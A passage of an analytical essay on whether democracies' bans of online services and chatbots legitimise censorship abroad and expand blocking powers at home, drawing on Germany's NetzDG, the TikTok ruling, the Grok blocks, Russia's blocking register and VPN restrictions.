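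A pretext is easier to expose when an authority has to publish its reasons and defend them before a judge, because outsiders can compare those reasons with what it blocked. Readers can make that comparison for the Turkish posts, whose subjects are known, but not for the American letter. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Martin describes the June order as its second major action against the company in a few months. The security concern may have been entirely genuine, but without the letter or the evidence behind it, nobody outside the government can tell whether the dispute played any part.

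## Whether democratic bans legitimise repression abroad

Opponents of bans argue that much of the harm falls on people in other countries, whose governments may use a democracy's ban as an excuse for repression. Nearly all the evidence concerns social networks and laws on deleting posts, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

The argument has four premises:

1. Other governments notice democratic bans and cite them.
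2. Some of them then restrict more than they otherwise would.
3. They do so because the precedent lowers the cost of repression.
4. The copies lack the safeguards of the original.

A government that wants to block X before an election might expect anger at home, criticism from Washington and Brussels, and resistance from the company. If a respected democracy has just blocked a similar service, ministers can cite that block in answer to all three, and a block that seemed not worth the backlash may now seem worthwhile. The precedent does this harm only if the government already wants to block the service, expected opposition is holding it back, and the precedent helps it answer that opposition. The harm is worse if the government copies the block without its limits, since a four-week order from a judge in Dublin could become a permanent order from a ministry elsewhere.

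### The case for worrying

Campbell and Perrino (2025) wrote *The Global Impact of a US TikTok Ban* for the Internet Society shortly before the US Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law. India, Senegal and Nepal had already banned TikTok at some point, and Albania had announced a ban. Campbell and Perrino feared that an American ban would speed up this trend until what people can do online depends on the country they are in.

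The Center for Democracy and Technology, which defeated Pennsylvania's blocking law in 2004, put more weight on America's reputation. Its free expression director, Kate Ruane, pointed out that the State Department had often criticised governments for cutting off American services. In NBC News' *A TikTok ban could embolden authoritarian censorship, experts warn*, she said a ban would be "license to authoritarian regimes" to cut off American services too. The Washington Free Beacon's *NBC News Cites TikTok-Funded Expert To Slam 'Authoritarian' TikTok Ban* reports that her organisation took more than $100,000 from TikTok in 2022, which is a reason to check her claim against what governments did afterwards.

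The Intercept reports that when Nigeria blocked Twitter in 2021, the US State Department said such restrictions had "no place in a democracy". After the TikTok ruling, David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the United States had lost much of its moral authority to criticise such restrictions.

Three law professors who had filed a brief against the TikTok law gave a more specific warning. In *TikTok v. Garland Opens the Door to Global Censorship*, Chander, Hans and Lee (2025) argue that other governments could copy the American formula of "divest or shut down". A government could cite national security to demand that Facebook or YouTube sell its local business to an approved buyer, and so gain influence over what the platform shows. It could then cite the Supreme Court's ruling to defend the demand in its own courts.

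A well-known theory in political science explains why democratic bans might legitimise repression abroad. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a standard of conduct spreads. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once about a third of states have joined, by the paper's estimate, others follow with much less persuasion because they want to look respectable. Eventually people take the standard for granted. Critics of bans fear the reverse, that when respected states abandon a standard, breaking it will stop being embarrassing.

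Katerina Linos argues in *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion* (2013) that most voters know little about any given policy, so they are reassured when a large, familiar country has already adopted it. Politicians therefore cite such countries even when a smaller one has more relevant experience. If Linos is right, foreign precedents matter most where leaders need votes, so democratic bans may do more to legitimise repression in flawed democracies than in dictatorships.

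### Governments do cite one another

The best-documented precedent is Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which parliament passed in June 2017. It required social networks with more than two million users in Germany to delete illegal posts that people reported, but it did not block any service. Companies had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts and usually a week for the rest, and risked fines of up to €50 million.

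A Philippine bill cited Germany's NetzDG nine days before the German parliament approved it. By February 2018, Human Rights Watch had found Russia, Singapore and the Philippines citing the law as a positive example. Mchangama and Fiss (2019) collected more cases in *The Digital Berlin Wall*, written for Justitia, a Danish think tank that promotes free speech. A senior Venezuelan official praised the law's fines before his country adopted a law against hatred. President Lukashenko of Belarus reportedly cited the German justice minister to defend his treatment of online opponents.

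Some politicians who cited Germany's NetzDG got the law wrong. Malaysia's communications minister defended an act against fake news by saying that Germany had its own anti-fake-news law, but the NetzDG did not cover false news as such. The Philippine bill on false news contained the same mistake. These politicians seem to have cared more about Germany's name than about what its law said.

Established democracies also follow precedents set elsewhere. On 29 June 2020, after a border clash with China in which Indian soldiers died, India announced a block on 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had more users in India than in any other country. The government said the apps secretly sent users' data abroad and that blocking them protected India's security and sovereignty. By the end of the year India had blocked more than 200 Chinese apps.

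Mishra, Yan and Schroeder (2022), in *TikTok Politics*, interviewed ten experts and analysed 6,388 Indian tweets about the TikTok ban. They found intense nationalism and many demands for a ban. But the biggest wave of tweets came before the border clash and arose from a quarrel between fans of a YouTube star and fans of a TikTok star. They interpreted the average tone, 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, as general support, although that score is close to neutral. India therefore had its own reasons for the ban and did not need a Western example.

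In August, President Trump ordered restrictions on TikTok. The White House's *Executive Order on Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok* mentions India's ban and quotes the Indian ministry's accusation. India's own democratic status is contested, since V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy. But Trump would very likely have restricted TikTok even without India's ban, since American officials had begun reviewing the app's ownership in 2019 and the order also cites earlier bans on government phones.

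The language of internet control has moved in the same direction. *Beyond the Ban* (Cristiano and Monsees, 2025) traces the use of "digital sovereignty", a state's claim to control its own networks and data. People once associated the phrase mainly with China and Russia, but the EU now uses it for its own policies. Cristiano and Monsees warn that the idea may take on authoritarian connotations when governments use it against foreign interference.

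### How Justitia reached 25 countries

Governments clearly cite each other, but it is much harder to establish whether they restrict more as a result. The most quoted evidence is a count in *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020), a follow-up to Justitia's first study. Mchangama and Alkiviadou read laws, bills and official statements, sorted them by their link to Germany, and concluded that the influence of Germany's NetzDG had extended, "directly or indirectly", to at least 25 countries and the EU.

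| Link to the NetzDG | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reference in the law, supporting documents or official statements | 13 countries and the EU | Russia, Turkey, Singapore, France |
| A link through another law that cited the NetzDG | 2 countries | Nigeria, Cambodia |
| No link beyond similarity | 10 countries | Australia, India, Vietnam, Ethiopia |

In ten of the 25 countries, the only evidence of influence is that the laws are similar. According to the study, countries followed the German template "whether by conscious policy or not". Australia is on the list, but it passed its law after an Australian gunman attacked two mosques in New Zealand. Cambodia set up its drafting group in 2010, seven years before the NetzDG, and is included because officials later studied Singapore's law.

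The first row has weak entries too. For Brazil, the link is one senator's remark during a debate on amendments. The conclusion lists Austria as an explicit reference, but a table in the appendix records no mention of the NetzDG, although the Austrian government did tell the European Commission that it was drawing on "the German and French initiatives". The total also mixes laws with proposals. France's constitutional court struck down most of its version, Malaysia repealed its act after a change of government, and Kyrgyzstan's president sent a bill back to parliament.

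A bigger problem is that the researchers looked for laws resembling the NetzDG, but not for governments that knew about it and did nothing. They also did not compare the pace of new laws before and after 2017. Suppose 50 governments were already planning to make platforms delete posts because all had seen the same quarrels over Facebook. If half of them cited Germany as a convenient example, a researcher would find 25 citations even though the German law had changed nothing.

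Mchangama and his co-authors argue that the NetzDG gave these governments a justification and a basic model, a more careful claim than readers might infer from the headline number. Mchangama and Fiss accept that several of the countries already had harsh restrictions and might have tightened them anyway. Mchangama and Alkiviadou say it would be misleading to blame Germany for the laws of authoritarian states.

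Copied text would be better evidence than a speech. Nigeria is the closest case, because critics accused the senator behind a 2019 bill of plagiarising Singapore's law on online falsehoods. He replied that countries with similar problems need similar laws. But Singapore's law dealt with false statements and let a minister order corrections, and neither feature came from Germany, so anything Nigeria copied was mostly Singapore's own work.

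### Russia had its own reasons

Russia has often cited Western examples, and its case shows how hard it is to tell whether they cause repression or only serve as an excuse for it. In July 2017, members of the ruling party submitted a bill that referred to the NetzDG, and Reporters Without Borders called the bill a copy-and-paste job. In 2019, the Kremlin defended its new laws on "unreliable information" by saying that European countries also regulated such information harshly.

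Laine and Lassila (2021), in *Internet and media repression in Russia*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, attribute the repression mainly to domestic causes. After large protests in the winter of 2011 to 2012, the government restricted foreign ownership of the media, made popular bloggers register, and labelled critics "foreign agents". Television, its best channel to the public, was also losing trust. Almost 80% of Russians trusted television as a source of information in 2009, but only 46% did in 2021, while trust in the internet and social media rose from around 10% to more than 40%. These domestic pressures gave the government enough reason to control the internet.

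Laine and Lassila still expected autocracies to invoke Western practice, and warned that YouTube's removal of two German channels of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, might backfire. In February 2022, German regulators banned RT's German channel because it had no licence, and a day later Russia closed the Moscow bureau of Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster. Russia openly presented the closure as a response, which makes the causal link unusually clear. But this was retaliation, which puts pressure on the country that acted first and, unlike legitimation, does not depend on anyone believing that bans have become acceptable.

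The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022. In a statement published by Fight for the Future (2025), an American digital rights group, Benjamin Ismail of the anti-censorship organisation GreatFire says the ban "provided justification for further actions by Russia". Russia blocked Facebook that week and cited discrimination against Russian media. However, it had begun restricting Facebook on 25 February, the day after it invaded Ukraine and several days before the EU acted. Russia was trying to hide the war from its own people and probably didn't need the EU's example to do this.

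### Safeguards that do not travel

The fourth premise appears to have the best support. The table compares the NetzDG with measures in four countries where politicians or officials cited it.

| Country | Time to remove a post | What had to go | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 2017 law | 24 hours, or usually a week in less obvious cases | Posts that broke any of 22 provisions of the criminal code | Fines of up to €50 million |
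| Venezuela, 2017 law | Six hours after posting | Propaganda for war or for "political" and other hatred | Fines for platforms, 10 to 20 years in prison for users |
| Philippines, 2019 bill | Unspecified | False information, or information likely to mislead the public | Fines or up to 20 years in prison |
| Russia, 2019 laws | On the regulator's notice | "Unreliable information" and blatant disrespect for the state | Fines, and blocking by internet providers |
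| Turkey, 2020 law | 48 hours to respond | A long list, including violations of privacy and personal rights | Fines of up to $1.5 million, and slower service for companies without a local representative |

The foreign versions of the German law have shorter deadlines, vaguer offences or harsher penalties. Russia and Turkey also added the power to cut off or slow a service, which the German law lacked.

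Human Rights Watch complained, though, that the original NetzDG gave users no judicial oversight and no right of appeal when a company deleted a lawful post. Most of the protection came from Germany's independent courts and its narrower criminal law, which other countries could not import by copying the text. Independent judges can also stop a flawed copy. France's version failed because French judges objected to its short deadlines and to leaving decisions about legality to companies.

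The premise also assumes that copying took place. If Venezuela's government would have passed a law against "hatred" in any case, the law lacks the German safeguards because the government never intended to include any, not because they were lost in copying.

For AI services, this suggests that the form of a democratic order matters as much as the decision to issue one. A British or Irish block would come with a published judgment and an expiry date, so a government that cited it to justify its own block would invite comparison on both points. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 came in an unpublished letter without a judge's approval. A ministry abroad could copy that procedure exactly and accept almost no limits on its power.

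### Does a precedent make repression cheaper?

A government that blocks a service can face foreign criticism, public anger, or trouble with the company. An earlier ban by a democracy might reduce each of these.

The United States condemned Nigeria's Twitter ban at a time when America had no comparable ban in force, yet the block lasted about seven months, until Twitter accepted the government's conditions. A loss of American moral authority could not have made that criticism much less effective. But criticism may have prevented other bans that nobody knows about, and a loss of authority would matter in those cases.

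A precedent may also change how the public in the criticising country judges similar actions abroad. Chow and Levin (2024), as reported in *The transnational impacts of American discrimination against minorities* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026), found that American human rights violations affected whether Americans saw other countries' actions as breaking norms. If American voters are unconcerned by a foreign ban because their own government did the same, their politicians have less reason to object.

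#### Experiments in India, Britain and China

Gruffydd-Jones came closest to a controlled test of public opinion abroad, though the subject was minority rights. The July 2019 online survey had 1,313 participants in India. Some, chosen at random, read a paragraph about discrimination against minorities in the United States, while a control group read general information about minorities around the world. All participants then rated how serious discrimination was in India and answered three questions about rules to protect minorities.

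Reading about America lowered the share who thought discrimination against minorities should be illegal in India from 79% to 72.2%. This is a large effect for one paragraph, since the gap between Hindus and other Indians on that question was 9.2 points. People who had read about America also rated discrimination in India as about 5 points less serious on a 100-point scale, and the drop was especially large among those who strongly liked the United States.

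Two British surveys in 2020 measured only how much discrimination people saw in Britain, so they cannot show whether support for protective rules fell there. In March, among 426 people, those who read about America rated British discrimination 5.7 points higher. In September, after the murder of George Floyd, the same text had no overall effect on 455 people, as liberals' ratings rose by 5.3 points and conservatives' fell by 7.1. In an earlier study in China, news of American discrimination made people more concerned about minorities at home and more supportive of their rights.

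Gruffydd-Jones suggests that the difference depends on how much people already talk about an issue. In China, the news raised a subject that the media seldom discuss critically. In India, where people already argued about it, the news may have made breaking the norm seem more acceptable. The British surveys fit this explanation only partly. Concern did not fall in the second survey, which differed from the first in two ways, one being that participants also read a text about discrimination in Britain. The Indian sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole and underrepresented Muslims.

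Applying this evidence to chatbots assumes that the pattern found for minority rights also holds for internet blocks, and that government decisions follow the same pattern as survey opinions. If it did carry over, a democratic ban would do the most damage in countries where people already argue about blocking and admire the country that imposed the ban. India would be a likely candidate. In China, news of an American ban might even make people more critical of their own censorship.

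#### What companies learn to do

Precedents set by democracies may help authoritarian governments most directly by weakening companies' resistance to their demands. In September 2021, Apple and Google gave in to Russian demands and removed opposition leader Alexei Navalny's tactical voting app. Laine and Lassila argue that if platforms come to see political content as a commercial risk in democracies, they will give way more easily to authoritarian governments too.

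A ban that makes a provider build a technical control can also help censors abroad, even if nobody ever cites the ban. In a comment that Mchangama and Fiss quote, Daphne Keller of Stanford University warned that once platforms can filter what users say, governments around the world will want to use the filters. AI providers are building comparable tools, such as the country-by-country limits that X promised for Grok's images. Software that blocks a sexual deepfake in one country could block a cartoon of the president in another, and a government could ask for it whether or not democracies approve.

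### What happened after the TikTok ruling

Several commentators predicted that an American ban on TikTok would encourage censorship abroad. Goldman wrote in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* that the ruling "will surely embolden other countries to ban TikTok", and that American apps would be next. Ramya Krishnan, a lawyer, called a ban a "gift to authoritarian regimes" on a panel recorded in Tech Policy Press' *TikTok, National Security and the First Amendment*. SFLC.in's *What a TikTok Ban Would Mean for the U.S. Defense* reports that its founder, the Indian digital rights lawyer Mishi Choudhary, expects India to use an American ban to justify further crackdowns.

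None of these predictions named a date or a number of countries, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. The United States also never carried out a lasting ban. TikTok went dark for less than a day in January 2025 and came back when President-elect Trump promised a reprieve. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025) records that his administration then put off enforcement four times, until December 2025. According to a House Republican Policy Committee memo, the dispute ended with a joint venture that the administration accepted as a "qualified divestiture". This gave foreign governments the precedent of a forced sale, which is closer to what Chander and colleagues feared than to a copycat ban.

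In a note for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, Stanley (2025) expects continued American efforts to restrict foreign-owned internet services. A longer ban may yet provide a better test of whether democratic bans legitimise repression abroad.

Governments have restricted more services since the ruling. In September 2025, Nepal ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X, because the companies had not registered with the government. It lifted the block within days, after police killed protesters. TikTok, the app the United States had targeted, had registered and stayed online, so Nepal does not appear to have been copying the United States. Russia degraded WhatsApp and Jordan blocked Telegram, and all three governments had domestic reasons for their restrictions.

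Two cases from before the ruling are also doubtful. Albania announced its one-year TikTok ban in December 2024, after Congress had passed the American law. But the ban followed the killing of a teenager in a fight between pupils, and the opposition said the government wanted to suppress dissent. Goldman writes that China banned WhatsApp "possibly in response to the TikTok ban". Apple did remove WhatsApp from its Chinese store in April 2024, on the government's orders, while the American bill was going through Congress. However, China's network filter had blocked WhatsApp since 2017, so few users there lost much.

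India, Senegal and Nepal had all banned TikTok before Congress passed its law, so some bans after January 2025 were likely whatever the Supreme Court decided. The prediction of copycat bans remains unproven, but it has not been refuted either, because the American ban that was supposed to prompt them hardly happened.

### Who blocked first

China and Iran were blocking Facebook and Twitter in 2009, long before any American ban on a social network. A Turkish court acted against Grok's posts in July 2025, six months before Indonesia blocked the chatbot. These governments did not wait for a democratic example. Democratic restraint did not prevent censorship either, since China built the world's largest internet filter during the decades when the United States was promoting an open internet.

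This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a British block on X would lead China to censor more, but it is weaker against the argument about countries in between. China would block Facebook whatever Britain did, so its behaviour is very little evidence of what an undecided government would do. The precedent might matter in Malaysia, Kenya or Nepal, where ministers face elections, courts and a press that can embarrass them.

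#### Reciprocity

Some supporters of a TikTok ban accept that it sets a precedent and think the precedent is a good one. Wu (2024), in *When It Comes to TikTok, the World's Democracies Have Played the Sucker*, argues that democracies have let China reach their citizens through its apps while China kept out apps from democracies. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who helped write the TikTok law, called this a "basic lack of reciprocity", according to The Intercept. *TikTok Decision Won't Solve the Real Issue* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that the focus on one app distracts from this wider imbalance.

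Under a rule of reciprocity, a democracy would restrict services only from countries that block its own. China could not fairly cite such a ban to justify its own blocking, since it could end the ban by opening its market. A government that blocked X to silence its opponents could not fairly cite the ban either, because the United States does not block that country's social networks.

The reciprocity rule also has drawbacks. It restricts what Americans can see because of what the Chinese government does to Chinese people. Other governments can easily adopt it, as Russia did when it closed Deutsche Welle's bureau. It also fits AI poorly. China blocks ChatGPT, but OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve China, so the Chinese government could answer that American companies themselves had shut out its citizens. Reciprocity would not justify the blocks of Grok either, because those concerned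 sexual deepfakes.

Another option is for democracies to set precedents that are of little use to a censor. Freedom House's *Rather Than Ban TikTok, the Best Way to Protect App Users* (2025) accepts that TikTok posed serious security and human rights concerns, but recommends stronger privacy, transparency and security rules instead. Campbell and Perrino also want higher standards for every service. A government that copied a ban would gain a way to silence its citizens, but copying a strict privacy law would mostly protect their data. General rules work slowly, though, and an uncooperative provider such as DeepSeek in Italy may ignore them.

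### Precedents for blocking AI

Justitia's count ended in 2020, before any government had cut off a chatbot, and whether governments cite democratic AI bans remains an open question. Answering it would mean searching orders, ministers' statements and parliamentary debates in many languages. No undisputed democracy has yet ordered its internet providers to block an AI service, so the available precedents are looser ones, such as Italy's orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek or the British threat against X. A loose precedent may be enough, since news reports called the Italian orders bans and Malaysia's minister invoked the NetzDG without describing it accurately.

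Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within a week of each other in January 2026. All three governments were reacting to the same images from the chatbot, which is enough to explain the timing without imitation. Malaysia was already in dispute with X and xAI, so Indonesia's example may have affected the date of its block but not the decision. Britain raised the possibility of blocking X in the same few days, and the scandal over the images is enough to explain that too.

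### What would show cause

A study of whether democratic bans cause blocking abroad would have to include governments that took no action. Suppose Britain blocks a chatbot, and researchers pick 30 governments that follow British politics closely, judged by language, legal tradition and news coverage. These governments blocked 60 foreign services in the two years before the British order and 90 in the two years after, a rise of 50%. The researchers also find 30 similar governments that pay Britain little attention, whose blocks rose from 50 to 70, or 40%. Without the British order, the first group would probably have blocked about 84 services, so the order explains perhaps six of the 30 extra blocks. Researchers who counted only the first group, or only the governments that mentioned Britain, could have attributed many more to the order.

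If a ministry wrote its order before the democratic ban, as Cambodia began its law before the NetzDG, the ban could only have influenced later changes. Researchers could compare successive drafts with the text of the ban to see what officials copied, and score each order on safeguards such as a judge's approval and an end date. That would test the fourth premise without relying on speeches.

Evidence on the third premise would have to come from people who weighed the consequences of a block. Interviews with former officials, leaked minutes or court files might show that a minister asked how Washington would react and an adviser answered that Washington had done the same. Researchers could also check whether democracies with their own bans criticise foreign blocks less often, and whether companies obey blocking orders faster.

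Reversals offer another way to test whether the German precedent helped other governments. French judges struck down their country's version of the NetzDG in 2020, and Germany replaced most of the original in 2024, when EU rules took over. If the precedent was still helping other governments, new laws of this type should have become rarer or milder after Germany replaced its own. If nothing changed, either the precedent never mattered or its effects outlast it, and researchers would need the drafts and interviews to tell which.

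AI makes this influence harder to study because a scandal like Grok's reaches every government at once. The American order of June 2026 would be easier to study because it arose from a dispute between one company and one government, came without warning and ended after 18 days. Few governments have AI companies whose foreign customers they could cut off, and the most important of these governments is China's. Researchers could check whether these governments became more willing to give such orders after June, and whether their officials mentioned the American order when giving them.

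## Whether blocking powers grow at home

A block may also change the country that orders it, whether or not anyone abroad notices. Britain could block a chatbot this year for good reasons, and a later government could use the same powers against a service that merely embarrasses ministers. A block could leave filters and laws in place, create pressure to restrict the VPNs people use to get round it, and get the public used to losing access to online services.

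Filters are often expensive to install but cheap to extend to new websites. Suppose a traffic-inspection system costs €50 million and adding one more website to it costs €1,000. A ministry willing to pay €100,000 to block an awkward website would not build the system for that, but it would add the website to a system already built to enforce a child-protection law. This reason to expect blocking to expand is much weaker for DNS blocks, because the first one costs little more than the hundredth.

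### Russia's register of banned sites

Russia's blocking system began with child protection and now covers most independent news. *Internet blocks as a tool of political censorship* (2022), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, traces the change. In 2012, parliament amended a child protection law and set up a national register of banned pages, run by the regulator Roskomnadzor. Later laws kept adding to it.

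| Year | What the state added |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 | Child abuse images, ways to commit suicide, how to make or buy drugs, and anything a court had banned |
| 2013 | Calls to riots, "extremist" activity or unauthorised protests, with no court involved |
| 2017 | Material from "undesirable" organisations, and rules for VPNs |
| 2019 | Disrespect for the state, "unreliable" information, and filtering equipment inside providers' networks |
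| 2021 | Unlawful election material, and confidential information about officials and judges |

The first political blocks came in March 2014, less than three months after the 2013 expansion, when Roskomnadzor blocked three opposition news sites and the blog of opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It first said that Navalny was breaking the terms of his house arrest by blogging. That was not a legal ground for blocking, and a few weeks later prosecutors said instead that the blog had called people to unauthorised protests. They cited two posts, but the block covered the whole blog, and a Moscow court upheld it in July.

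The political blocks also had weaker safeguards than the others. Damir Gainutdinov, a Russian lawyer, told OVD-Info that the authorities warn a website's owner and wait a day before blocking the site over drugs, suicide or pornography. When prosecutors act against protest calls or "fake news", they block the site first and notify the owner afterwards.

Much of the growth was bureaucratic. A dozen agencies have their own categories of sites to block, and Artem Kozlyuk, who heads the monitoring group Roskomsvoboda, suspects that some have monthly targets. One district prosecutor's office specialised in sites about electric fishing rods. At the start of 2025, the tax service accounted for the most blocked sites, with 142,400, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks a Record 417K Websites in 2024* (2025).

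Roskomsvoboda counted 261 blocked resources in Russia in 2012. In 2021 it counted 63,554 blocked by court order and 8,421 blocked at Roskomnadzor's request. But the register opened only in November 2012, so the first figure covers about two months. At that rate a full year would have had about 1,600 blocks, and the 2021 total was about 45 times as high. Official figures count pages instead. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026) reports that Roskomnadzor says it blocked 1.289 million pages in 2025, up 59% from the year before. That implies about 811,000 pages in 2024, when a count based on Roskomsvoboda's data found 523,000 websites.

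The official breakdown for 2025 shows that the register has moved away from its original focus. Child abuse images and drugs, two of the original categories, made up about 30% of the total. Roskomnadzor blocked more items on LGBTQ themes (170,300) than child abuse images (155,600). Items about getting around the blocks rose from about 7,000 to more than 93,000 in a year.

Russia's case shows that a blocking register can widen, but it is poor evidence that a child-protection law *causes* political censorship. Freedom House already rated Russia as Not Free in 2012, and parliament passed the law together with heavier fines for protesters and a law against "foreign agents". From the first day, the law's clause on court-banned material covered "extremist" texts. A government already planning to silence its opponents probably chose child protection because few people would object to it. The equipment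 made a clearer difference, since Russia could not block Telegram in 2018 but could slow down YouTube after 2019.

### Lists of child abuse sites in democracies

Several democracies set up blocklists for child abuse images in the 2000s, so there are about 20 years of evidence on whether such lists spread in countries with working courts and elections. The best-documented list is British. In 2004 the telecoms company BT built a filter called Cleanfeed to block web addresses listed by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity funded largely by the internet industry. Other providers followed under government pressure, though no law required it.

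The IWF's list still covers only child sexual abuse, but courts have extended the filtering technique to other sites. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a pirate site. The judge agreed, partly because BT would only be applying a technique it already used for another purpose. This is an example of the cost argument in a democracy. Orders against The Pirate Bay and dozens of other pirate sites followed, and courts later extended blocking to online shops selling counterfeit watches.

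Each of those steps went through a judge, and none concerned politics. The wartime blocks on Russian state media were political, and no court approved them beforehand. In 2022 the EU used sanctions law to require internet providers, among others, to stop carrying RT and Sputnik, and Britain used its own sanctions law to make providers block websites belonging to the companies behind them. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT that July. People can reasonably defend blocking a hostile state's propaganda during an invasion, but blocking had expanded from child abuse images to news outlets in less than 20 years.

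The lists have also produced mistakes, which outsiders usually found by accident:

- In December 2008 the IWF listed a Wikipedia page that showed a 1976 album cover with a naked girl. The filters sent all of their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared addresses, so Wikipedia could not tell vandals from anyone else and stopped many British users from editing without an account. The IWF removed the page from its list after four days.
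- In March 2012 a Danish police error put about 8,000 lawful sites, including Google and Facebook, on the country's list for several hours.
- Finnish police listed the website of Matti Nikki, a critic who had published addresses from the secret list to show that many were lawful. The Supreme Administrative Court sided with the police in 2013, because Nikki's links led to abuse images.

The clearest case of one agency adopting another's blocking power comes from Australia. Police had been using a general clause in the telecommunications law to have providers block the worst child abuse sites. In 2013 the financial regulator used the same clause against investment fraud and cut off about 1,200 unrelated websites that shared an IP address with its target. It then found that an earlier request had blocked about 250,000 more, nearly all with no real content. Parliament had passed no new law, and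 the public learned of the blocks only because a community education group asked why its website had vanished. Yet a few months earlier the same government had dropped a plan for a compulsory national filter after years of public opposition.

### The law that Germany never used

German politicians gave up a blocking power without ever using it. In June 2009 parliament passed a law requiring larger internet providers to block websites that the police had put on a secret list for carrying child abuse images. More than 130,000 people had signed a petition against it, arguing that the police should have the images deleted at the source and that a secret list would grow. A senior Christian Democrat had already talked about extending blocks to violent video games.

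The Free Democrats, who opposed the law, entered government after the September 2009 election. The president signed the law in February 2010, but the interior ministry told the police not to draw up a list and to concentrate on deletion. According to police figures, hosting companies abroad were removing most of the reported images within weeks. Parliament repealed the law in December 2011.

When Germany repealed the law, no provider had a working filter to dismantle, no agency relied on one, and the governing coalition's junior partner had campaigned against the law. Repeal would probably have been harder after five years of use. Network blocking still came to Germany later. In 2018 a Munich court ordered Vodafone to block the pirate film site kinox.to, and in 2021 providers and rights holders set up a private body that approved blocks without a judge. That body changed its rules in 2025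 and now acts only on court orders, so Germany's safeguards have become stronger in one respect since blocking began.

### Pressure on VPNs

When people get around a restriction, officials have a reason to restrict the tools they used. Russia went furthest. It passed a VPN law in 2017, and its internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked 197 VPN services in 2024, according to *The Great Russian Firewall*, a report from the Warsaw research institute OSW. By February 2026 the total was 469, according to *Russia*, a 2026 report on the country's internet censorship. In September 2025 Russia introduced fines for advertising ways around the blocks, and courts can now treat VPN use as an aggravating factor in a crime. In 2025 it also began penalizing deliberate searches for "extremist" material, having previously punished only those who spread it.

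Democracies have considered milder versions, and the trigger was age checks on pornography rather than any block of an AI service.

#### Britain

Within two months of the British checks, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was monitoring how people got round the Online Safety Act 2023, and that services promoting VPNs as a way round it could face enforcement action. The government then asked the public whether to set a minimum age for VPNs. Its answer, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), was "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs".

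The government's own research weakened the case for a ban. *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in a government-commissioned study of more than 2,000 children, about a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN, but only around 7% of children had done so to reach age-restricted content. Nearly half of those who dodged an age check entered a false date of birth. Companies and charities had also warned that age checks would push children towards riskier VPNs and expose millions of adults' data. In the full consultation, 34% of respondents would have put restricting children's access to VPNs first and 38% preferred education, although the respondents chose to take part and are not a representative sample.

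The government kept the option open. It asked Ofcom to study how services could detect circumvention, including by VPN, and said it would go further if the evidence justified it. Its rules for the services themselves are expanding quickly. It will bar social networks from serving under-16s and bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual content. It has also taken powers to make every chatbot deal with illegal content, including those the 2023 Act did not cover. If Ofcom can enforce the new duties in the same way as the old ones, it will be able to ask a court to block services that were outside its reach when parliament debated blocking.

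#### The European Union

The EU has not restricted VPNs, but officials have begun discussing them as a problem. In January 2026 the European Parliament's research service wrote that VPNs may be "a loophole" in child-protection law, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament think tank suggests VPN crackdown amid online age verification push* (2026). heise's *Age verification* describes the same paper as a call for rules against circumvention. TechRadar's *From essential security tools to restricted circumvention software* reports that in April Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, worried privacy advocates with remarks about the EU's new age-check app but did not call for a VPN ban. A research paper and a press statement are far from legislation, and the British experience suggests that many such ideas go no further.

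#### American states

Utah passed SB 73, which took effect in part on 6 May 2026 and requires pornography sites to check the age of anyone physically in Utah, whatever location their IP address suggests. *New Utah Age-Verification Provisions Go Into Effect*, from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, adds that sites may not encourage people to use a VPN. A site's operator can see only the VPN server's address and cannot tell whether a visitor who seems to be in Amsterdam is really in Salt Lake City. To be safe, the operator would have to check everyone's age worldwide or block every known VPN address.

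Aylo, which owns Pornhub, sued. On 24 September a federal judge, David Barlow, suspended the location rules while the case continues, writing that the law "essentially imposes strict liability" on sites for working out where users are. KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit* reports that the senator who sponsored the law agreed that lawmakers may have gone too far, and may rewrite that part. Alajaji (2026), in *Court Agrees with EFF*, presents the ruling as support for the Electronic Frontier Foundation's long-standing argument that the law required something technically impossible. By early November Utah was enforcing its ordinary age checks but not the VPN rules, according to TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*.

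Wisconsin's bill was blunter and would have required pornography sites to block every visitor using a known VPN. Legislators removed that clause in February 2026 after widespread protest, and Governor Tony Evers vetoed the rest on 3 April. 404 Media's *Wisconsinites Can Keep Watching Porn After Governor Vetoes Age Verification Bill* quotes his objection to the bill's "intrusion into the personal privacy" of residents.

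Pressure on VPNs therefore arrives within months, but so far these democracies have mostly resisted it. A government's own survey stopped one proposal, a judge stopped another, and a public campaign followed by a veto stopped a third. Businesses also depend on VPNs, which gives VPNs powerful defenders that a blocked chatbot's users would lack. Even so, all of these proposals appeared within about a year of one another, and a failed proposal can return in the next session, as Utah's may.

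### What the public comes to accept

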